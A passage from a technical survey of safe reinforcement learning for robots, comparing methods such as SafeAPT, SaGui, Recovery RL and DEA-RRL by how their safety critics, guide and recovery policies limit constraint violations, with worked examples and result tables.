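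Caution stopped helping to prevent catastrophes at pole lengths of 1.5 and above, where nearly every method had one in every episode. CARL (State) earned more reward by keeping the pole up for longer, but this only delayed the catastrophe.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the warning threshold β. Lowering it makes warnings more frequent, but did not reliably reduce catastrophes. With β = 0.25, the car often did not turn at all, and sometimes drove into boundaries it had never encountered in pretraining. With β = 0.75, the car had the most collisions as its width increased. The threshold made little difference for the pole or the balls.

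CARL did less well in a later comparison by Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021). *MESA* tested it against their own method, which trains a safety critic on recordings from several environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. CARL did best on one navigation task but made little progress on another. On a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot with disabled joints, it stayed safe mostly because it made little progress with the task. Luo and colleagues suspect that CARL's planning algorithm is the cause. The half-cheetah result is hard to reconcile with CARL's strong results in the original paper, though Zhang and colleagues stopped after ten episodes, when the other methods had had little time to learn.

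### SafeAPT: correcting the simulator's safety scores on the robot

CARL has to predict the result of every plan with its models. *SafeAPT* (Safety-Aware Policy Transfer; Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) prepares a large collection of complete policies in simulation, called a *repertoire*, and uses trials on the real robot to find out which ones are safe.

One task is to hit a hockey puck to a chosen spot on a table. An evolutionary algorithm divides the table into small cells and looks for a policy for each. It tests every candidate under several simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and records the lowest safety score. If two policies send the puck to the same cell, it keeps the one whose worst case is safer.

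On the real robot, SafeAPT predicts the reward and safety of each policy with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. Their initial predictions are the simulated scores. The robot may try a policy only if:

μ − κσ ≥ L

Here μ is the predicted safety score, σ is its uncertainty, L is the lowest acceptable score, and κ sets the degree of caution. Among the policies that pass, SafeAPT chooses the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward. After each trial it updates both models.

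In a simulated asteroid landing, for example, the lander has to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40. With κ = 2, a policy with a predicted lowest altitude of 60 metres and an uncertainty of 15 fails the check, because 60 − 2 × 15 = 30, which is below the limit. If further trials reduce the uncertainty to 8, the policy passes, because 60 − 2 × 8 = 44. In the experiment, the lander first hovered at about 200 metres and then gradually moved lower. If the Gaussian process is accurate, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to about 2.3% per trial.

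The table gives the average number of violations per experiment, with 20 trials in simulation and 15 on a real robot arm.

| Method | Asteroid lander | Simulated arm avoiding unsafe regions | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| No safety model updated on the robot | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Repertoire from one simulated condition | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
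| Safe search without a repertoire | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

Without the updated safety model, the agent relied on the simulated scores and exceeded the safety limit in most simulated hockey trials. Even the worst case across several simulations poorly predicted what happened in the target environment. A repertoire built under a single simulated condition also led to more violations on every task than one built under varied conditions.

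SafeAPT had no safety violations on the real arm in eight experiments, which totaled 120 trials. If the trials were independent, a method with a true violation rate of 2.5% per trial would still get this result about 5% of the time. The arm also reached 97% of the maximum reward, so it did not stay safe by avoiding the task.

SafeAPT checks a policy only before a trial begins. If the puck starts to slide towards the edge, the robot cannot switch to another policy. SafeAPT can also choose only from the policies in its repertoire, although Kaushik and colleagues suggest that another safe method could refine the chosen policy afterwards.

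### Protective Policy Transfer: a second policy for staying upright

*Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) lets the robot switch policies in the middle of a trial. The robot has a task policy, trained to walk or run, and a separate *protective policy*, trained mainly to avoid falling. Training for the protective policy starts from states that the robot reaches when random noise disturbs the task policy's actions, so the protective policy learns to recover from the situations in which the robot will need it.

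A third network estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one more step with the task policy and then followed the protective policy. The robot switches to the protective policy when this estimate falls below one threshold and returns to the task policy when it rises above another. With a single threshold, the robot tended to switch back and forth and end up in states unlike those either policy was trained on.

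In the target environment, both thresholds start at the most cautious setting. The algorithm lowers the threshold for leaving the task policy until the robot has an unsafe trial, then raises it by one step. It does the same with the threshold for returning to the task. Since each search stops at the first unsafe trial, the robot can have at most two unsafe trials during adaptation. This limit does not apply after adaptation, when the robot uses the thresholds that earned the highest reward. As written, the algorithm can select thresholds from a trial in which the robot fell.

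Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated legged robots. Three were tested in a different physics simulator with delayed controls, and the fourth had weaker motors and had to climb steps. The method earned 1.7 to 4.8 times as much reward as a policy trained only on randomised simulations. A general-purpose search for the thresholds earned even more, but caused 7 to 10 failed trials on average.

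The design depends on the protective policy coping better with a new environment than the task policy does. Yu and colleagues measured this on three of the robots. In the new simulator, the task policy stayed safe for 15 to 30% of the maximum episode length, and the protective policy for 75 to 100%. Fast running is more sensitive to the exact physical conditions than standing upright is. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail on other tasks. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a later method, also trains a backup policy in simulation and uses it as a shield.

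## SaGui: a safe guide trained without a task hands over to a learner

In Protective Policy Transfer, the second policy only keeps the robot upright. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), the second policy also acts as a teacher. The method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), first trains a *guide* in a source environment where safety violations are acceptable. The guide receives the cost signal but no task reward, because the designer may not know the robot's task yet. A new policy, the *student*, then learns the task in the target environment, and the guide takes control when the student gets into an unsafe situation.

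Since the guide's training does not depend on any task, one guide could in principle serve many students.

### Training a guide to explore

An agent that only has to avoid cost can simply stand still, but then it collects no useful data for a student. SaGui therefore rewards the guide for moving and for varying its actions:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ (distance moved at step t + α · H(π(sₜ)))] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

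H is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable its actions are, and α is the weight on entropy. The algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, enforces the budget d with an adjustable weight on cost, like the λ of a CMDP.

Rewarding entropy alone does not make a guide explore widely. If the staircase robot picks every direction at random, its movements mostly cancel out and it stays near its starting point. Yang and colleagues trained such a guide for comparison, and it was safe but covered a smaller area than the one with the distance bonus. The distance bonus also has a flaw, because a robot driving in circles earns it in full. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, instead reward a policy for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states. Their algorithm measures how unusual a state is by its distance to the nearest other states visited, so driving in circles earns little. Yang (2023),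 in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reports that guides trained this way improved both safety and learning speed on later tasks.

### When the guide takes over

Yang and colleagues tested two rules for sharing control. Under *control-switch*, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first step that incurs a cost and keeps control until the episode ends. Under *linear-decay*, the guide has control with a probability that starts at 1 and falls steadily over training, regardless of how safe the student is. Early in training, this rule can switch between guide and student at any step. Later, it chooses one of them for the whole episode.

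Under control-switch, the guide takes over only after a violation has happened, whereas SQRL's mask is meant to predict violations. The guide would therefore take over from the staircase robot only after it had fallen down the stairs. Control-switch suits problems where a few unsafe steps per episode are tolerable, such as driving briefly through a marked area.

In those problems it limits the damage well, because the student can cause at most one unsafe step per episode before the guide takes over. Yang and colleagues train the guide to keep its expected cost within d even when it starts from a state where a violation has just occurred. If this training succeeds, the expected total cost is at most about d + 1. But the student may enter states that the guide never encountered in training, where the guide may not keep the cost low.

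### Pulling the student towards the guide

The student also learns to imitate the guide, through an extra term in its reward:

r(s, a) + β log π_guide(a | s)

The logarithm is close to zero for actions the guide would probably take and strongly negative for actions it would almost never take. The weight β is the same multiplier that penalises the student's cost, so the incentive to imitate the guide weakens once the student is safe.

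Suppose that near the stairs the guide reverses with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.01. The logarithms are about −0.1 and −4.6. With β = 2, the student's penalty is 9 points larger for driving on than for reversing. With β = 0.1, the difference is only 0.45 points, so the student can pass the stairs if its route requires it. The guide's influence has to weaken in this way because the guide was trained without a destination, and a student that kept copying it would move around without heading for its own.

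### Learning from actions the student did not choose

After a takeover, the recorded actions come from the guide. They show the student what happens in dangerous states, but they follow the guide's habits. A neural network that learns values partly from its own estimates can become unstable when another policy supplies most of the data. SaGui counters this with *importance weighting*, which multiplies each recorded step's influence on learning by:

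w = π_student(a | s) / π_guide(a | s), kept between 0.1 and 2

Steps the student chose itself have a weight of 1. Here is an example for one state near the stairs:

| Action | Guide's probability | Student's probability | Ratio | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reverse | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.78 | 7.8 | 2 |

With the raw ratios, the weighted data would match the student's choices exactly, since 0.10 × 7.8 = 0.78. But a single left turn by the guide would count as much as 156 reversals, so a few rare actions could dominate the training. With the limits, left turns make up about 45% of the total weight, compared with 10% of the raw data and 78% of the student's choices.

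The weights correct for the choice of action but not for the states reached through the guide's earlier actions. SaGui also computes each weight when it records the step, so the weight becomes outdated as the student changes. As a further precaution, the experiments draw 75% of each training batch from the student's own steps and 25% from the guide's. Recovery RL avoids the weights: when the recovery policy replaces the learner's action, it records the original action as if the learner had carried it out.

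### The theorem and its state abstraction

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps its expected cost within budget on the source task will also do so on the target task. The two tasks must have the same actions, and the source's cost budget must be no larger than the target's. The main condition concerns the *state abstraction*, a function that converts each state of the target task into the simpler kind of state the guide was trained on. In the experiments, this function deletes the sensor readings that locate the goal.

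The deleted information must not matter for safety. If two states look the same to the guide, the same action must lead to the same expected future cost in both.

The proof uses a hypothetical agent that takes its first T steps in the source task and the rest in the target task. Increasing T by one replaces a target state with an average over the target states that look the same to the guide. These states all have the same expected cost, so the agent's expected cost is the same for every T. A guide that stays within budget in the source task therefore also does so in the target task.

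This construction derives the source task's dynamics and costs from those of the target task, so it does not cover a simulator whose wheels grip better than the real ones.

An unfamiliar hazard also breaks the condition. Suppose the guide trained in a room with stairs, but the real room also has a glass table that its sensors do not detect. Two positions equally far from the stairs look identical to the guide, even if one is beside the table. If the guide's expected cost was 3 in training and it now hits the table four times per episode on average, its expected cost rises to 7, above a budget of 5. The distance bonus adds to the danger because the guide learned to roam in order to earn it. When the student hits the table, control passes to a policy that cannot detect the table either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if costs or movements change between the tasks, the source task may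 provide no useful safety information.

As written, the condition must hold for every policy in the target task, but the proof only needs it for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does. The expected cost of a student that drives straight at its goal depends on whether a hazard lies in the way, so the deleted goal readings matter for its safety. The theorem therefore covers the guide acting alone, and the safety of the student and of the shared control has to be shown by experiment.

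### Three navigation tasks

The experiments used Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards and fragile vases. Each unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Map | Robot | Obstacles | What moves between episodes, apart from the robot | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Nothing | 5 |
| Semi-Dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Goal | 8 |
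| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Goal, hazards and vase | 25 |

Yang and colleagues ran every method ten times. Two baselines, SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), learned the task from scratch. Two more used the same algorithms but trained first to explore for the distance bonus and then on the task. The fifth baseline, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), used an expert that could already perform the target task and could take over from the student.

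Only EGPO and SaGui with control-switch kept their average cost within the limit throughout training. SaGui also soon earned nearly as much reward as EGPO, although its guide was trained without information about the goal. The algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit at first on the two easier maps and never became safe on the hardest. Linear-decay did not keep training safe on the Semi-Dynamic and Dynamic maps.

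Pretraining alone did not make the two standard algorithms safer and sometimes made them worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy and value estimates trained for one reward adapt badly to another. The effect may depend on the pair of tasks. When Mani and colleagues transferred a CPO policy from a button-pressing task to a goal-reaching one, it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch. Also transferring and fine-tuning learned features about the safety of each state improved both its learning speed and its safety.

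SaGui with control-switch was the only method whose final student was both safe and successful on its own on all three maps, while EGPO's student still needed its expert.

An agent could stay within the limit by averaging 25 unsafe steps per episode and still take 100,000 of them in a Dynamic run, since those runs lasted at least 4 million steps, or 4,000 full episodes. The limits appear to apply to undiscounted totals, because the plotted costs extend to about 300 and a discounted total could not exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. The theorem bounds discounted cost, so it does not directly establish that even the guide meets these limits.

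Yang and colleagues tested the parts of SaGui separately on the Static map:

- **Only the student acts.** It eventually became safe but exceeded the limit early in training.
- **Only the guide acts.** Data collection was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.
- **The imitation weight is fixed or follows a schedule.** Safety did not change, but the student learned more slowly.
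- **The guide has no distance bonus.** Data collection stayed safe, but the student needed more steps to find a good policy.

Sharing control therefore made training safe, while imitation and a well-travelled guide mostly made it faster. These tests cover only the simplest map.

The results do not count the steps and violations from the guide's own training. Yang and colleagues argue that these become negligible when one guide serves many tasks. But all of their target tasks involve driving to a goal, so the experiments do not show how well a guide serves tasks with very different rewards.

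### Adaptive guidance for changing lanes

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, called SRATRL, to a simulated car that has to reach the rightmost lane of a busy highway. The teacher in SRATRL learned in a simpler highway environment with a reward for distance moved.

The cost here is a graded number that rises as the car gets too close to another vehicle:

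c = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 metres per second, the cost is 0 for a gap of 24 metres or more and 0.5 for a gap of 12 metres. Once the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. Because the cost is graded, the teacher can intervene after a near miss, before a crash.

The threshold changes after each round of training:

new τ = τ + 0.5 × (r* − r), kept between 0 and a maximum

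Here r is the share of recent steps that the teacher controlled, and r* is a reference rate. Recent cost therefore affects τ only through the number of takeovers. With r* = 0.05, the best of the four values tested, τ falls by 0.1 if the teacher controlled 25% of those steps and rises by 0.02 if it controlled 1%.

This rule reinforces itself. A higher threshold causes fewer takeovers, which lowers r and raises the threshold again, even if the student is no safer. The reference rate therefore acts as a tipping point rather than a target: once r falls below it, the teacher takes over less and less. A rule based on the measured cost would not have this weakness.

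The table shows the results after 500,000 training steps. In the last column, the other cars follow trajectories recorded on a real highway, US-101. PPO-Lagrangian, like SAC-Lagrangian, adjusts a weight on cost and has no teacher.

| Method | Crashes, medium traffic | Average cost, medium traffic | Speed (m/s), medium traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1% | 0.11 | 21.8 | 9% |
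| EGPO | 3% | 0.60 | 20.7 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning the teacher's policy | 3% | 0.84 | 20.5 | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 0.68 | 20.3 | 15% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 8% | 1.69 | 20.8 | 39% |

SRATRL did best on every measure, but its advantage in avoiding crashes nearly disappeared on recorded traffic, where all the methods crashed more often. Recorded cars cannot brake for the learner, which may explain part of the increase. These results are for policies that had finished training. Huang and colleagues also plot crash rates during training, and SRATRL's stayed low.

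In medium traffic, the teacher alone crashed 1% of the time but drove at only 18.8 metres per second. The final student matched that crash rate while driving faster and incurring less than half the teacher's average cost, so the teacher was useful without being good at the task.

With takeovers alone, using a fixed threshold and no imitation term or importance weights, the trained student crashed in 39% of medium-traffic episodes, far more often than PPO-Lagrangian without a teacher. Adding the weights reduced this to 21%, adding imitation reduced it to 6%, and making the threshold adaptive reduced it to 1%. EGPO also relies on takeovers but crashed in only 3% of episodes, so the 39% may partly reflect the fixed threshold.

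Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in reward between the shared policy and the teacher, but they do not claim that SRATRL provably satisfies a cost limit. At their discount factor of 0.99, even under the most favourable assumptions, the bound is below the largest possible difference in reward only if interventions remove more than 99% of the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities.

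## Recovery RL: a second policy, trained on recorded failures, that takes over

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., introduced in 2020 and published in 2021) uses two policies. A task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and a recovery policy is trained only to lower the predicted risk of a constraint violation. The recovery policy is meant to take over before a violation, whereas SaGui's guide takes over only after the student has broken a constraint. The recovery policy and a safety critic both learn from recorded failures before the agent acts in the target environment.

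Most safe RL methods at the time, including SQRL, trained a single policy both to earn reward and to limit risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues argued that these goals often conflict, because learning a task requires trying many behaviours and staying safe means avoiding some of them. A policy that has to do both may end up worse at its task.

### How the two policies share control

The safety critic learns with the same recursion as in SQRL, and a violation again ends the episode. The *switching rule* determines which action the agent carries out:

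action = a_task if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise

Here a_task is the task policy's proposal, a_rec is the recovery policy's action, and ε is the risk threshold. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The critic and the recovery policy train on the offline data.
2. In the target environment, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
3. The agent carries out the proposal if it passes, and the recovery policy's action if it does not.
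4. The agent records the step in two versions. The version with the action it carried out goes to the critic and the recovery policy. The version with the proposed action goes to the task policy.
5. All three parts train on the new data, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

SQRL's mask can only filter actions sampled from the task policy. A recovery policy can make the staircase robot reverse at C, even if the task policy would almost never sample that action.

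The recovery policy keeps control until the task policy proposes an action that passes, which may take one step or many. The critic's estimate applies to the two policies acting together, because both control the robot. An action that would be dangerous if the task policy acted alone can therefore pass once the recovery policy reliably prevents the accident.

### Why the task policy learns from its own proposal

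*Relabelling*, which means recording the proposed action in place of the one executed, solves a practical problem, although it looks like falsifying the data. Suppose the staircase robot loses 1 point per step. From B, the detour to the door takes six steps. The short way takes two, one to C and one around the tight turn, but whenever the robot proposes the turn, the recovery policy reverses the robot to B.

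Without relabelling, the task policy's data contain only the reversal, so its estimate for driving on at C stays at −1, the value of a door one step away. From B, the route through C therefore appears to lose 2 points in total, compared with 6 for the detour. The robot keeps returning to C, and the recovery policy sends it back each time.

With relabelling, the data show that the robot proposed to drive on at C and arrived at B. The estimate for driving on falls to −1 − 6 = −7, which makes the route through C worth −8, and the robot takes the detour. From the task policy's point of view, the top of the stairs behaves like a wall that pushes the robot back. In symbols, it learns in an altered environment:

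P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise

P is the probability of reaching state s′. The altered environment keeps changing because the critic and recovery policy are still learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the usual theory for a fixed environment applies only if these two stop changing after pretraining, and leave formal guarantees to future work.

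In the example, reversing at C is also worth −7, the same as proposing to drive on. Training therefore doesn't steer the task policy toward the safe action, so removing the recovery policy after training may be dangerous.

Relabelling suits *off-policy* algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which can learn from another policy's steps. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn from runs of the policy being trained. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that relabelled steps bias on-policy updates. Their method updates the policy only on steps where it was in control, but still counts what happens during a recovery towards the value of earlier actions.

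### Two ways to find a safe action

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The *model-free* version is a neural network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk in each state. The *model-based* version learns a world model, samples sequences of actions, and looks for the one with the lowest total risk over the next H steps:

total risk = E[Q(s₀, a₀) + Q(s₁, a₁) + … + Q(s_H, a_H)]

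The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. H ranged from 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task. For tasks with ordinary measurements as input, the planner was PETS, which CARL also builds on. For camera images, the world model compressed each image into a short list of numbers and then predicted how those numbers would change.

Planning can make up for errors in the critic. Suppose the critic wrongly gives a left turn a risk of 0.10 and correctly gives reversing a risk of 0.20. The model-free policy turns left. The planner also adds the risk estimates for the next two states. If those are 0.50 and 0.70 after the left turn, and 0.10 and 0.05 after reversing, the totals are 1.30 and 0.35, so the planner reverses.

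### How far ahead the critic warns

As in SQRL, discounting limits how many steps before a violation the critic can reject an action. If an action is certain to lead to a violation in k steps, the critic rejects it only if γᵏ is above ε. The table applies this condition to the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues published for model-free recovery. The distances are calculated from those settings and are not results from the paper.

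| Task | γ | ε | Earliest warning | Risk at that distance | Risk one step further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 0.38 | 0.32 |
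| Image Maze | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0.0503 | 0.028 |

The warning comes later if the violation is not certain. With the Navigation 2 settings, a violation with a probability of one half triggers a warning two steps ahead (0.21) but not three (0.14). A violation on the next step triggers no warning if its probability is below 0.2/0.65, or about 31%.

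Three steps are probably enough in Navigation 2, where the agent is a point that moves by the amount it chooses and has no momentum. They are too few for a robot that needs four steps to brake. Suppose the robot proposes an action that would leave it unable to stop before falling four steps from now. The risk is 0.18, so the action is allowed. One step later the risk is 0.27 and the recovery policy takes over, but it is too late to prevent the fall.

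For the critic to warn ten steps ahead at the same threshold, γ would have to be just above 0.85. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates for different values of γ, they found that when γ was too high, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Similarly, Ju and colleagues found that a critic with a shorter horizon worked better on a four-legged robot.

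### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

The simulated tasks were three two-dimensional navigation problems, a maze that the agent saw only through a camera, and two tasks with a robot gripper. In Object Extraction, the gripper had to lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. The second gripper task was the same but added an arm that swung through the workspace, and touching the arm was also a violation.

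Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained soft actor-critic and five safe methods, including SQRL, running each method ten times per task. All the methods used soft actor-critic to learn the task, and every method with a safety critic received the same offline data. The comparison therefore mainly tests ways of using a safety critic rather than ways of training one.

Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The older methods often had similar success rates but violated the constraints far more. The exception was the task with the swinging arm, where Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best alternative. It also lost most of its advantage on both gripper tasks when it used the model-free recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

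The researchers tuned γ and ε for Recovery RL first, then used the same values for the other methods. This ensured that every critic trained the same way, but it may have favoured Recovery RL. They did tune the other methods' penalty weights, which strongly affected those methods' results.

The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot whose delicate, cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. Recovery RL also did better in a second experiment, where the robot had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

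The robot experiment compared Recovery RL with far fewer methods than the simulations did. It included only unconstrained training and one method that adds a weighted penalty for predicted risk. It did not include SQRL, so the threefold gain does not show that a recovery policy beats action masking on real hardware.

### Which parts made the difference

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed one part at a time on Object Extraction:

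- **No pretraining.** Performance fell sharply when the critic and the recovery policy had to learn everything online.
- **No online updates.** Performance fell much less when both stayed as they were after pretraining.
- **No relabelling.** The agent rarely completed the task at all, as the staircase example would suggest.

They used 20,000 offline transitions in the main experiment, but 1,000 were enough for good performance, and results became much worse only below that. The full set had 363 transitions containing a violating state, so the smaller set had only about 18 if the proportion was the same. This is encouraging for anyone who has to produce such recordings, but it comes from a single simulated task in which all failures look much alike.

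### When the recovery policy fails, and when it is never called

A violation can happen because the recovery policy failed to prevent it or because the critic never triggered the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control at each violation. In Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already active in 95% of violations with the model-free version and 98% with the model-based version. In the maze, the figures were 83% and 86%. On the surgical robot with the printed obstacles, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, because the critic had rated the task policy's action as safe every time.

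The high figures in Object Extraction could come from late warnings rather than a poor recovery policy, since, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out, a warning that comes too late also counts as a failure of recovery. At the published settings, the critic's warnings in this task could come at most four steps ahead with model-free recovery and six with model-based recovery, which may not be enough once a block has begun to tip.

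The Recovery RL paper suggests that where recovery is hard to learn, the agent could call a human supervisor instead. That could help in Object Extraction, since an alarm came before nearly every violation, but it would not have helped on the surgical robot, where no alarm came. The robot's critic had to judge risk from small camera images after training on only 6,000 transitions.

*SEVI*, published in October 2026, addresses such missed warnings. It keeps the switching design but also hands control to the recovery policy when the critic's uncertainty is above a second threshold. In the main test, a real robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Each method had three training sessions of three hours each.

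| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery policy with an SQRL-style critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty test | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods shared one recovery policy, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the uncertainty test. In two simulated tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13% compared with the SQRL-style critic. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI's critic detected only 57% of the runs that ended unsafely, compared with 51% for the SQRL-style critic. Its main advantage there was that it raised fewer false alarms. Another successor on robot arms, *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), checks each action with a world model before switching to the recovery policy.

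A recovery policy that often fails can be worse than having none. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO and tested it on simulated legged robots. A fixed recovery policy took over whenever the robot left a region the designer had marked as safe. On the two robots with reliable recovery policies, falls during training dropped from about 3,900 to 1,300 and from about 17,500 to 1,750. On the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, falls rose from about 37,600 to 52,000. When tested from states that a trained robot had reached, Ant's recovery policy succeeded in only 70 to 91% of attempts.

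These results do not apply directly to the original Recovery RL, which uses a learned critic to trigger recovery and continues to train the recovery policy. They also do not show that relabelling caused the failure on Ant. With Daneshmand and colleagues' own method, Ant fell only about 870 times, but based on their tests, they attribute this mainly to another feature, which trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions from successful recoveries only. The task policy thereby learns to recover by itself, which it would have little incentive to learn if it could always rely on the recovery policy.

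### The violations in the training data

Recovery RL reduces violations during learning by using data from earlier violations. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 offline transitions (11%) contained a violating state. Making the robot hit obstacles hundreds of times at the start seems at odds with the aim of sparing it. Across tasks, the share of violating transitions ranged from 2% in Object Extraction to 17% in the maze with camera images.

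Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that causing failures under supervision can spare the robot many uncontrolled ones later. On the surgical robot, they started the instrument at random positions and guided it towards the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, a simple controller guided the gripper to the blocks and added random noise once it was close. A supervisor can keep such contacts slow and stop the robot at any moment.

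Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a staged failure does compared with an uncontrolled one. If a staged contact causes a tenth of the wear of an uncontrolled one, 649 staged contacts cause as much wear as about 65 uncontrolled ones, and the recordings reduce total wear once they prevent more than that. The same recordings can serve several training runs and tasks, which makes the trade more attractive. The number of separate collisions may also be lower than 649, since one contact can last more than one step.

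Staged accidents can also lack variety, a second weakness that the damage count does not measure. Steering a robot straight at an obstacle gives the critic data on only one way of hitting it. A task policy on its way to a target may clip the same obstacle sideways and at another speed, so the critic has to extrapolate. This could explain the missed warnings on the surgical robot, although Thananjeyan and colleagues did not test it. Accidents from earlier tasks, which they mention as another source of data, could add variety.

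SEVI's recovery policy instead learns from recordings of people steering the robot by remote control from states close to failure back to safety, 200 times for the USB task. These rescues cause less damage than collisions and show directly how to recover. But SEVI's critic still needs examples of failure to learn what the robot has to be rescued from.

### Dead ends: when the boundary is too cautious

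Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Tongji University objected in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) that Recovery RL interferes too much. They built their alternative, DEA-RRL, around *dead ends*, states from which every possible policy leads to a violation. The staircase robot is in a dead end once it is moving too fast and is too close to the stairs to brake in time. An ideal backup would block only the actions that lead into dead ends.

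According to Zhang and colleagues, Recovery RL blocks more actions than necessary because its critic measures how safe a state is for the task policy. An untrained task policy makes mistakes nearly everywhere, so the critic marks many harmless states as dangerous. The agent then avoids them and never collects the experience that would correct the error. Thananjeyan and colleagues define the risk for the task and recovery policies together, which weakens this criticism. But starting from recordings of deliberate failures could easily be enough to make the critic too cautious at first.

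DEA-RRL's critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then handing control to the recovery policy permanently. In the staircase example, only the tight turn at C carries a risk by this measure. Driving on from A or B has zero risk because the recovery policy can still stop at the next position.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this critic can keep the agent out of all dead ends. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness, that the critic is exact for the best possible recovery policy, and that every dead end leads to a violation within H steps. The threshold then has to be:

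ε = γᴴ

For γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.35. As with the warning distance, the critic has to predict accidents as far ahead as the longest delay between losing control and the accident. Real robots have some randomness and their critics make errors, so Zhang and colleagues use a lower threshold in practice.

The new target is harder to learn from recordings. Suppose one recording shows a robot that brakes near the stairs but then falls, and another shows a robot at rest that reverses to safety. A recovery policy that combines the two can rescue a moving robot, although no recording shows the whole manoeuvre. But combining many steps accumulates errors, especially for actions that no recording contains. DEA-RRL therefore trains its critic only on recorded actions, using *implicit Q-learning*. The recovery policy may still try unrecorded actions, because an unknown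 action is better than one known to fail, and a version restricted to recorded actions was unsafe.

The tests used five driving and walking tasks in the Safety Gym simulator, which SaGui also used, but here any violation ended the episode. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the total number of violations during training.

| Task | Unconstrained: reward | Violations | Recovery RL: reward | Violations | DEA-RRL: reward | Violations |
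|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 1,642 | 2.8 | 311 | 2.9 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 3,330 | 7.5 | 92 | 20.8 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 12,375 | 1.2 | 408 | 14.1 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 14,850 | 1.8 | 1,006 | 15.4 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 31,450 | 7.0 | 546 | 7.0 | 706 |

Recovery RL was safe on the harder tasks but learned very little, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. DEA-RRL earned far more reward on three of the five tasks and had fewer training violations on four. On DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot, it had more violations than Recovery RL and no higher reward. DEA-RRL's final policies were also less safe on CarGoal1, where they broke the constraint in 9% of test episodes, compared with 4% for Recovery RL.

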